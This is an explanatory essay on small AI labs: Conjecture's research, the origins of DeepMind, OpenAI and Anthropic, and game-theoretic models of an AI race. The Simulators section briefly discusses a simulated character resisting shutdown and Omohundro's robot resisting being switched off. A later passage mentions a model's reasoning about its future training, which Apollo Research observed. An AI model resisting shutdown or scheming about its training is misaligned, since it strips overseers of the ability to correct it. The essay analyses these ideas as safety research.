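The policy's main weakness was that it concentrated power. Leahy, as chief executive, had access to every secret project and decided whether a leak was deliberate, although Alfour would judge a case against Leahy. Employees who knew only their own projects could not easily tell whether the company was making AI more dangerous. The trusted outsiders helped only when someone wanted to publish, so they provided no check on work that stayed secret.

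Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar policies. By November 2022 many had expressed support, but none had publicly committed to doing so, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately, according to *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (Conjecture, 2022). Developers kept releasing more capable models. It is hard to say whether the policy did any good even at Conjecture, since outsiders cannot judge the value of findings they have not seen.

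### Language models as simulators

In September 2022, researchers at Conjecture writing under the name Janus published *Simulators*, an essay about what kind of thing a language model is. They argued that GPT-3 was not an agent, a genie or an oracle. These were the three kinds of advanced AI that earlier writers on AI safety had mostly imagined, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Janus' Simulators*. An agent pursues a goal by itself, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next one, and an oracle only answers questions.

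A language model gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which determine what happens next from the way things are now. Those laws apply to people and rocks alike, and they don't share people's goals. Janus likewise distinguished the model, which Janus called a simulator, from the characters in its text, called simulacra.

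Janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model that predicts text can simulate agents with any goals, and with any level of skill up to its own limit. A better model can also write a foolish character more convincingly. For example, if a user asks for a story in which a burglar tries to open a safe and a guard tries to stop him, the model may write clever plans for both without taking either side. If the story then moves to another town, both characters disappear without any resistance from the model.

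Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off so that it can keep winning, but a model that only learns to predict text has no such reason to resist. During training it never chooses its own input, so training gives it no direct incentive to control what comes next. The model could still simulate a character who wants to survive. If the model's text can operate a computer, that character's plans may have real effects, regardless of any goals the model itself has.

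The account is a much better fit for models trained only to predict text than for the models most people use now. Developers train those further with people's ratings and with rewards for completing tasks, which might give them more stable goals. *Simulators* limited its claim to models that had really learned the objective of prediction. It offered arguments and examples rather than experiments, so it gave researchers few ways to find out when the account was wrong.

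Conjecture wrote in its retrospective that the essay was popular and had probably improved people's intuitions, but that experienced alignment researchers had not found it helpful. The company thought it had spent too many months on the essay. It also wrote that most of its other work had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem".

### Separating features that share neurons

A few weeks later Conjecture published its most influential technical work, which was in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Researchers had hoped to understand networks one neuron at a time, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One likely explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (concepts) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

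For example, suppose a tiny network has two neurons and three features: cats, cars and France. Cats activate only the first neuron, in the direction (1, 0), and cars activate only the second, in the direction (0, 1). France activates both, in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Someone who watches only the second neuron will see it respond to both cars and France, and won't be able to say what it means.

Now suppose the neurons have the values (3, 4). There are two ways to explain this:

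(3, 4) = 5 × France

(3, 4) = 3 × cats + 4 × cars

Both are arithmetically correct, but the first is more likely if only a few features are usually active at once. The first also has a smaller total strength, 5 rather than 3 + 4 = 7, so a computer can choose between them by comparing totals.

In practice nobody knows the directions in advance. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried to find them in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the activity of a larger one. It takes a list y of the larger network's activity and turns it into a list c of feature strengths:

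c = ReLU(Wy + b)

ReLU changes any negative number to zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activity as Dc, where each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W, b and D to make this total as small as possible:

(error in rebuilding y) + α × (sum of the strengths in c)

The number α determines how strongly the penalty pushes the autoencoder to use few features. The columns of D always have length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the columns very long.

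An autoencoder might rebuild the activity well from the wrong features, so the researchers tested it on artificial data whose true features they knew. They made 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions and mixed about five at a time to produce some 15 million examples. For each true direction, they found the closest learned one, then averaged the similarities. The autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely for values of α from about 0.03 to 0.3, even when it had room for up to eight times as many features as the data contained.

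The results on a real language model were much less clear. The researchers trained a small model with 31 million parameters on the Wikipedia part of EleutherAI's Pile. Nobody knew its true features, so they used indirect signs to estimate how many there were. One sign suggested about 100,000, according to *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition"*. Another gave no confident estimate, and a third, which compared autoencoders of different sizes, didn't seem to work at all. The autoencoders may have been too small or poorly trained, or real networks may not store concepts in this way.

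Conjecture published these results early so that others could build on them. Its code was proprietary, so *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the artificial test with new code that anyone could use. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, who had commented on the original report, also replicated it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to real language models. Sharkey, who had left Conjecture by then, was a co-author.

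Anthropic developed much the same approach largely independently. In 2023 it used autoencoders to break down the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model into thousands of features, many of which people could understand. The largest autoencoder had room for about 131,000 features. The method soon became popular. The interpretability company Goodfire called sparse autoencoders the most successful tools of their kind so far. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* lists Conjecture's report first among its sources.

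A later result makes the method look less reliable. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that the usual quality scores were broadly similar for trained networks and networks with random parameters. A random network hasn't learned anything, so a good score doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found concepts the network learned. Researchers need other evidence, such as whether changing a feature changes the model's behaviour as expected.

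### Cognitive emulation

In February 2023 Conjecture announced that it would focus on a new approach called cognitive emulation. It aimed to build systems whose limits people could predict, rather than to align a general AI directly. Such a system would be good at chess "for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Its reasoning would follow steps that a person might take, but it would not copy the brain's neurons, and either neural networks or ordinary code could carry out each step.

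Conjecture used "Magic" to mean any computation that works although nobody understands how. Most of a large language model is Magic. Cognitive emulation would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it was. Conjecture compared this to Rust, a programming language that normally prevents certain memory errors and makes programmers label any code that lacks this protection.

Suppose a shop wants a system to handle refunds. A large language model could read a complaint and decide in one step, but nobody could be sure why it made that decision. A cognitive emulation might use a small language model to find the purchase date, ordinary code to compare it with the shop's rules, and another small model to write the reply. Staff could read what each part passed to the next. They could also work out beforehand that the system might wrongly refuse a refund but could not break into a customer's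 bank account, because no part would be able to.

Conjecture hoped to do this for much harder work, including alignment research. If the systems' abilities stayed within the human range, people could rely on laws and institutions that already work for humans. As a test, Conjecture proposed that replacing a person in a safety scheme with a cognitive emulation should not much change how the scheme behaves. It said that careless or malicious users could still cause a disaster, and that the systems would not be safe to leave unsupervised.

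### The critics and Conjecture's replies

Many readers liked the aim but could not tell how Conjecture meant to achieve it. A refund decision is easy to split up because people know the steps, but nobody can write down all the steps by which a scientist has a good idea, and even strong chess players rely on intuitions they can't explain. Cyc had already shown how much work it takes to put human reasoning into a form that people can check. Readers asked for a concrete research plan, and one thought the proposal was more of a wish than an agenda.

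Conjecture replied that it was withholding technical details because other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. This was consistent with its policy, and a method for building capable systems out of small parts might well have helped those developers. But withholding the details left outsiders with no way to judge whether a method existed. Conjecture could have let a few trusted researchers see the details and report whether the plan was plausible, as critics suggested.

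Some critics also doubted that understandable parts would make a predictable whole. A thousand copies of a human-like system, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person, would not behave like one employee. Society's rules work partly because people are slow and can't copy themselves. Conjecture did say that people would have to keep these systems within human capabilities, so it could answer that their speed and number should be limited too. Those limits would make the systems safer but much less useful for solving alignment quickly.

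Competitiveness was a bigger problem. Developers who accepted more Magic would probably reach general AI first, as Conjecture more or less admitted. It pointed out that AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, was stronger than Deep Blue and in some ways simpler, despite the great deal of specialised work people had put into Deep Blue. Leahy later replied that a plan should start from what would produce a safe system, even if that was slower than everyone else's approach. He relied on governments to stop the others, and Conjecture made its own proposals for international control.

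This reply is coherent, but it makes the technical plan depend on a political one that is at least as difficult. If governments did stop everyone else, other slow and careful approaches would also have time, and Conjecture would need to show that its own was better. If they didn't, a safe system that arrived several years late would not prevent a disaster.

Critics also argued that small labs usually gain influence by making things that larger labs can use. Anthropic could adopt sparse autoencoders without changing how it built its models, but a developer would have to start again to use cognitive emulation. Conjecture chose this approach deliberately because it thought that methods developers could easily add to their existing systems would not be enough. That may be right, but it meant that the work would be of little use to anyone else unless nearly all of it succeeded.

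Conjecture presented no experiment with its proposal. The approach promised capable systems that would stay within limits their makers had predicted, but Conjecture does not seem to have since published an experiment showing this. Readable steps alone would be weaker evidence, because large language models can also write out their reasoning.

### Did these contributions need an independent company?

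Sparse autoencoders are the most lasting of Conjecture's contributions, but they would probably have been developed without it. Three researchers did the work with a model small enough for a university to train. Sparse coding, the mathematical idea behind the method, dates from the 1990s, and Anthropic was working on the same problem. Conjecture may have sped up the method's development by some months by paying the researchers and letting them publish unfinished results. It had decided to publish such results more often after a disappointing first eight months. Conjecture then turned to cognitive emulation, several of its interpretability researchers left, and the method was developed further elsewhere.

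*Simulators* needed even fewer resources, since a writer with a grant and access to GPT-3 could have produced it. People still use its vocabulary, particularly the distinction between a model and the character it is playing, but the essay contains no method for making either one safe.

Only the secrecy policy and cognitive emulation depended on independence. A company selling a leading model would have little reason to hide its interest in published techniques, and even less to give up large neural networks. These two contributions also had the least visible influence. Large labs now try to keep their models' reasoning readable, and Apollo Research read GLM-5.3's reasoning and found thoughts about its future training. But the large labs were already exploring related ideas when Conjecture made its proposal, and they apply them to the kind of large network Conjecture wanted to avoid.

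Independence mattered more at EleutherAI. The companies that had large language models in 2021 could make money by keeping them private, and a university would have struggled to gather the compute and engineers. EleutherAI's software for testing language models is now a standard tool, and its models have been downloaded over 100 million times. But its lead in open models was short, as Meta made its 175-billion-parameter model available to researchers about three months after EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX.

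## How did small labs shape the large ones?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the strongest AI models of late 2026, all got some of their leading people from small labs. Google bought DeepMind, a London lab with three founders, in 2014. OpenAI started the next year, partly because its founders did not want Google to control general AI. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Some founders of each lab said they were worried about safety. They started a lot of safety research, but had much less success in limiting what the companies and their owners could do.

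### From Webmind to DeepMind

Shane Legg connects the small labs of around 2000 to the large ones of today. He was a software engineer at Webmind, Ben Goertzel's New York company, from September 1999 until it failed in 2001, according to Stackforce's *Shane Legg*, which copies his career profile. Goertzel also says that Legg worked for him.

Legg's next job was probably with Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive AI. In December 2001 Voss (2001), in *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, announced a new company with that provisional name, which would build a general intelligence engine. He wanted programmers and was willing to let them work remotely. Legg's profile lists nine months at an Adaptive Intelligence Inc. in Wellington, starting in January 2002. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* calls his employer a "big data firm", which doesn't fit, but his biography in Oxford Martin School's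 *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010) mentions work for American companies that specialised in AI. Given the matching name and dates, it would be quite a coincidence if this were a different company, but the link is still an inference.

Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" in the same period. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls asking friends for a book title in about 2002, because the working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. Voss told an Intel podcast that he, Goertzel and Legg decided on the term together. Goertzel's version is a little more believable, because it is more detailed and gives someone else the credit. The date seems about right, since Voss was advertising for people to engineer "artificial cognition" in 2001 and used the new term in *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*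 (2002).

Legg went back to university in 2003 to study AI. TIME reported in 2023 that, as an engineer, he had read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028. His doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian counterpart of the Singularity Institute. In 2009, as a researcher at University College London, he met Demis Hassabis. They founded DeepMind in 2010 with Hassabis's childhood friend Mustafa Suleyman, to build general AI and use it to solve humanity's problems.

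Webmind's influence on DeepMind is harder to trace. DeepMind became known for neural networks that learned by trial and error, which had little in common with Webmind's collection of cooperating programs. Legg may have picked up his ambition to build general AI from Webmind, but Kurzweil's book came out in 1999, the year Legg joined the company, and might have been enough to inspire him.

### DeepMind before Google

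In August 2010 Hassabis told the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that he was going to talk about ways to build AGI. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes him stalling before he said the word. The Singularity Institute organised the summit, and the investor Peter Thiel was one of the institute's main backers.

Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, according to Business Insider. At a party at Thiel's house, he brought up chess, which he knew Thiel loved, and talked about how a bishop and a knight have the same value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to see the three founders the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million. The New York Times reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel. So although the institute had stopped trying to build general AI by 2010, its conference and contacts helped the founders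 raise money for a lab that would try to build it.

Other investors were also interested in safety. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who donated to AI safety groups, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Elon Musk also invested, and later said he had wanted to keep an eye on what was happening in AI.

In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He also feared that large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

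But he didn't share the institute's view that researchers should work out how to make an AI provably friendly before building one. He thought any abstract analysis would be very shaky until researchers had a concrete idea of how general AI would work. Goertzel, his former boss, had argued much the same a year earlier.

Legg acted on his concern, at least inside DeepMind, where he led the technical safety team for general AI. In job interviews, he talked about how soon such AI might arrive and what it might do, to see how applicants reacted. He told TIME that many thought it was "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, who became chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future.

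### The sale to Google

Google confirmed in January 2014 that it had bought DeepMind but would not give the price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), by the news agency AFP, cited reports of $400 million to $500 million, and Pulse later used a reported figure of $600 million.

Pulse also used company filings to work out who had owned the shares. Thiel's Founders Fund had about 27%, Hassabis 21%, Suleyman 5% and Legg 4.5%. At $600 million, the fund's stake was worth about $164 million. The three founders together held only 31%, too little to decide the company's future by their own votes.

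DeepMind could have stayed independent, but Google offered compute and steady funding, according to 9to5Google's summary of Hodson's article in The Economist's magazine 1843. Facebook had also wanted to buy the lab, which must have helped the founders bargain. In the year before the sale, DeepMind and Google signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to a person familiar with the deal, it prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. An ethics board would have sole control of any general AI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

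Very little is known about this board, because neither company has published the agreement or a list of members. Press accounts describe a meeting of outside advisers, including Musk, at his rocket company SpaceX in August 2015, and mention no later one. In 2017 DeepMind set up a second, public ethics group. Suleyman said then that the first board dealt with the ethics of general AI, which he expected to be a matter for the next 10 to 30 years, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups, but one of them is still secret*. There is no public sign that the first board ever changed a decision.

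The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the founders had also spent years after the sale negotiating with Google to regain some independence. One idea was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because the founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring without agreeing.

Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis ran the combined group, which gave him more staff and influence inside Google but also made his lab responsible for Google's main AI product.

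The terms of the sale came up again in 2026, in a dispute over military work. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind after failing to stop a deal with the US defence department. The deal lets the department use Google's models for essentially anything it wants, including autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on the affair. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner wrote that he had wanted the lab to keep its existing commitment against supporting "killer robots", and that nearly all the senior people he asked for help had declined.

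The commentary treats the deal as a breach of a condition under which Hassabis sold the company. Turner's own article in Transformer, an AI policy publication, says more cautiously that Hassabis "tried to get safety guarantees". Without seeing the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke a binding promise, dropped a voluntary one or never fully agreed.

### What can a small lab secure when it sells?

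DeepMind got a good deal from Google in some respects. It had far more compute than it could have bought, stayed in London and kept its founders in charge of research for years. These terms were easy to keep because Google, which had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a few dozen researchers, wanted them to stay.

A promise that restrains the buyer is different, because somebody has to be able to enforce it. After the sale, Google owned the other party to the contract. A subsidiary can hardly sue its parent when the parent appoints its directors and pays its lawyers. The founders could threaten to resign, which may have protected them for a while, but that threat weakens as other people learn to do the same work.

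Another weakness of the ethics board was that its control would begin only when DeepMind had built general AI, and people still disagree about what counts. If Google could decide that a system didn't qualify, it could postpone the board's authority indefinitely. The board would also have had no say over the useful and possibly dangerous systems that came earlier, which are the ones companies sell and armies want.

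A lab in this position would do better to ask for a trigger that outsiders can check, such as the compute used in training or a named military use, and for an independent body to have the right to sue. It should also publish the terms. Secrecy probably made the agreement easier for Google to sign, but it also prevented employees, journalists and regulators from complaining of a breach. Buyers might not accept such terms, though. Google had plenty of money and other AI researchers, and a lab that needs compute to continue cannot hold out for long.

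### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders wanted to avoid this dependence on one company. Without mentioning DeepMind, they said in a public statement in 2015 that the world needed a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

Sam Altman wrote privately to Elon Musk in May 2015 that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anybody did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

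Musk had quarrelled with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who thought Musk worried too much about machines replacing people. Musk has said publicly that Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans, and that this convinced him Google needed a rival. Page's side of the story comes mostly from other people, but the quarrel also appears in Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. According to a LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby describes the founding of OpenAI as a betrayal of DeepMind. Musk had invested in DeepMind and, according to press accounts, had sat with its ethics advisers only four months before OpenAI's launch.

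OpenAI's founders soon began to worry that one of their own could become the single owner they feared. In 2017 they were discussing a for-profit company, and Musk wanted control of it. Ilya Sutskever wrote to him on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He said they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk left the board in early 2018.

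OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft because it needed far more compute than donors would pay for. It reorganised again in October 2025, leaving the original nonprofit with a minority of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. In November 2026, Newcomer and Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI 100*, a ranking of private companies, put OpenAI's value at $852 billion and its total funding at $186.4 billion. OpenAI thus avoided being bought, unlike DeepMind, but its investors expect a return on hundreds of times DeepMind's purchase price.

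### Anthropic

*The AI 100* lists eight founders of Anthropic, all of whom had worked at OpenAI, several on its largest models. Dario Amodei had been vice-president of research and his sister Daniela vice-president of safety and policy. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had studied how language models improve with more data and compute. Christopher Olah had led work on interpretability.

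Dario Amodei has explained the split in interviews. He said that a group at OpenAI had come to believe strongly that models would keep getting better with more compute, but that they would also need alignment work. He has denied press reports suggesting that the group left because of the deal with Microsoft, and said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could carry out your own with people you trust. This implies that the group didn't trust OpenAI's leaders enough. Both sides intended to build very capable AI, so the dispute was about who should build it and how carefully.

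Tallinn, who had held about 1% of DeepMind, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, worth $124 million. Anthropic's founders tried to settle who would control the company before they needed a buyer. They made it a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh its mission against profit, and in 2023 gave a trust with no financial stake in the company the power to choose a growing share of the board. The trust is closer to an enforceable safeguard than anything DeepMind is known to have got from Google, because its power is written into the company's charter and doesn't depend on a definition of general AI.

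Investors now have much more at stake. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The amount raised is over 130 times the highest price reported for DeepMind. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) put the company's value at its debut at $1.5 trillion. With so many shareholders, any decision to delay a profitable model for safety will cost some of them a great deal of money.

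The three companies are also close competitors. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported that one of Google's new models scored one point below OpenAI's best and four below Anthropic's on a widely used index. These scores don't show whether the founders made a race worse by starting rival labs.

### Did the concern for safety survive?

On a favourable reading of this history, the small labs brought safety into an industry that would otherwise have ignored it. The best evidence is probably a method that OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published together in 2017. Its six authors included Legg, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike. They wanted to give AI systems goals that are too complicated to write down. A person watched pairs of short video clips of the system's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict these choices,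 and the system then trained to get high scores from that network. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour.

Developers later used the same method to turn language models into assistants that follow instructions. Safety research by people from two small labs, one of which Google had already bought, therefore became a standard part of the product, in large part because customers want a model that does what they ask.

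Safety also still had supporters inside Google. By 2023 Legg had started an internal community for people interested in general AI, with around 600 members, or about a quarter of DeepMind's staff. He told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would solve the technical alignment problem by 2028. But he said there was nothing special about the methods Google was using to control how its new Gemini model behaved, and that more interesting ones might be needed a generation or two later.

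A less flattering reading is that the small labs mainly supplied the industry with founders, while the labs' worries lost influence as the companies grew. Google's refusal to give DeepMind independence and the Pentagon deal both support this reading, as does the end of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month, and moving to another lab was often how these people responded to a defeat.

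Both readings are partly right. Far more people now work on safety at these companies, and much of their research is good. But the founders' attempts to control how a company uses its systems, or who owns them, have mostly failed. Anthropic is the main exception so far, but it has been public for only a few weeks.

The favourable reading also gives the small labs too much credit if it assumes that nobody else would have raised the problem. Amodei and Olah worked on an influential 2016 list of practical safety problems while at Google Brain, part of a very large company. Legg recalled that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, had thought his forecast was pretty crazy. They changed their minds in 2023, when language models had become much more capable. Such models would probably have alarmed some leading researchers even if DeepMind and OpenAI had never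 existed, but by 2023 DeepMind had spent years hiring people to work on safety.

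## Does one more lab make a race more dangerous?

In most formal models of a race to general AI, an extra competitor makes disaster more likely. A small lab that stays far behind the leaders may be an exception, because it gives them little reason to hurry. But these models cover only competition, and many small labs had their largest effects through people and ideas that moved elsewhere.

### Racing to the precipice

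*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which only the first team to build a powerful AI matters. Each of n teams gets a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

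A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping safety precautions. If μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the difference in capability between the weakest possible team and the strongest. If μ is 10, it gains a tenth of that difference.

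Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). So it stays behind as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing its lead, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

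Now take e = 1 and μ = 1, so that s = Δ. The capabilities of n teams divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 pieces, which all have the same average length. The gap between the top two teams is one of these pieces, so it averages 1/(n + 1). The average chance of disaster is therefore

1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1),

or 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula, 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is no greater than e, gives the same results.

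The risks are this high because cutting corners helps so much when μ is 1. If μ is 10, the formulas give a risk of about 10% with two teams and 22% with five. Because the size of the effect depends on μ, its direction is more informative.

### Enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows any capability, even its own. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

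| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity lowers the risk in every row, since teams have less reason to gamble if they can live with a rival's success. Ignorance is the safest condition throughout. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut its safety, while a team that knows nothing has to consider that it might have won without cutting it. It is less clear whether teams should know everything or only their own capability. Knowing everything is safer here when e = 0.5, but with two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 42% if they know everything and 33% if they know only their own capability.

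Keeping progress secret can make a race more dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other over time. If a firm's internal progress stays hidden for longer, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain by abandoning a slow pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they have no slow pace to abandon. Real development goes on for years while labs watch each other's releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to a secretive lab like Safe Superintelligence.

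### What an entrant changes

When everyone's capabilities are known, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team, so a new lab affects the risk only if it reaches the top two. Suppose e is 1 and the top two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The chance of disaster is then 70%. A new lab at 0.5 leaves it unchanged, while one at 0.8 raises it to 90%.

An entrant can also make the race safer by pulling far ahead. If the top two teams are at 0.7 and 0.6, the risk is 90%, and a new lab at 1.0 lowers it to 70% because it can take more precautions. But on average, entry adds risk. A third team with a random capability has a two-in-three chance of reaching the top two, and it raises the average risk from 67% to 75%. A sixth team has a one-in-three chance and raises it from 83% to 86%.

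Small labs' capabilities fall in a lower range than those of large labs. GoodAI, with $10 million, was never likely to finish second behind Google, so in this version of the model it would have had almost no effect on how safely Google developed AI. A small lab can have a larger effect if it grows as fast as OpenAI did.

If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, a new team can make the race more dangerous even if it has no real chance of winning. This is because each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, which falls as the number of teams, n, rises. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. It describes late 2026 less well, because anyone can now compare the leading models on public tests.

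More teams can even lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With e = 1 and μ = 10, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

### Who enters the race?

Armstrong and colleagues took the number of teams as given. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, asked which teams would choose to compete if they all had to pay for research and only one could win. With two teams, i and j, team i's chance of winning is

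pᵢ = aᵢxᵢ / (bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ),

where x is the amount of research a team does, a is the highest chance of success its technology allows, and b is how hard the problem is for it. If each unit of research costs a fraction c of the prize, the team breaks even when the total research in the race reaches

ρ = a/c − b.

Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, and both a large lab and a small one have a = 0.5 and b = 10. A unit of research costs the large lab $1 billion and the less efficient small lab $2 billion. Then ρ is 40 for the large lab and 15 for the small one. If the large lab maximizes its chance of winning without expecting a loss, it buys 40 units. The small lab would lose money at any total above 15, so it stays out.

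A large lab that maximises profit buys much less, because extra units would cost more than they add to its expected winnings. In this example it buys 12.5 units. The small lab can then buy 2.5 units and have a 5% chance of winning. So some weaker labs can enter the race if the leader wants profit, but not if it is determined to win.

Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the number of serious competitors would probably never be very large, and counted about half a dozen in 2018. They also wrote that a second prize, such as a valuable system short of general AI, would attract more competitors. But in their formal result, the second prize makes the strongest team invest more, and weaker teams still stay out.

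The model fits the small labs rather badly because it assumes that nobody enters a race expecting to lose money. Marek Rosa was willing to spend his own fortune on GoodAI, and MIRI's donors weren't expecting a financial return. With backers like these, dozens of projects could exist in 2020 with little prospect of breaking even. The model better explains why so few of them got near the front of the race.

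### Staff, ideas and different designs

In both models, what a lab learns stays inside it. In practice, researchers change labs, as Shane Legg did when he left Webmind and eventually went to DeepMind. Some labs give their work away, as EleutherAI did, and a company that buys a lab can take on its whole staff. A lab that finishes tenth can therefore still speed up the one that finishes first.

Neither model allows for one lab's founding to cause another's, although OpenAI started partly in response to DeepMind. Armstrong and colleagues' model also assumes that safety only slows a team down. No team can discover a faster way to make AI safe and share it with the others, which is what many safety-minded founders hope to do.

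*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that a race to the bottom is more likely when firms' technologies are similar. If so, a lab that copies the leading language models is more worrying than one like Numenta, which tried something different. The paper also found that entry can be too low, because firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

### Founding a lab to make AI safer

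Founders who worry about safety usually believe that somebody will build general AI even if they don't, and they would rather it were somebody careful. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company's founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and weren't confident that it would go well.

Another argument is that safety researchers need the most capable models. EleutherAI pointed out that smaller models are not always good substitutes, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), though it opposes racing, notes that strong systems can help with safety research. A successful lab may also set an example that competitors copy.

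The usual reply is that every new lab adds competition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, each firm puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even when they expect general AI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well try to win.

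Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that a worse catastrophe doesn't deter firms from going first if it would hurt the winner and the loser equally. The harm then cancels out when a firm compares going first with waiting. This holds only if the rival will go ahead just as dangerously either way. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players who choose before a race begins can settle on restraint if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the benefit of winning.

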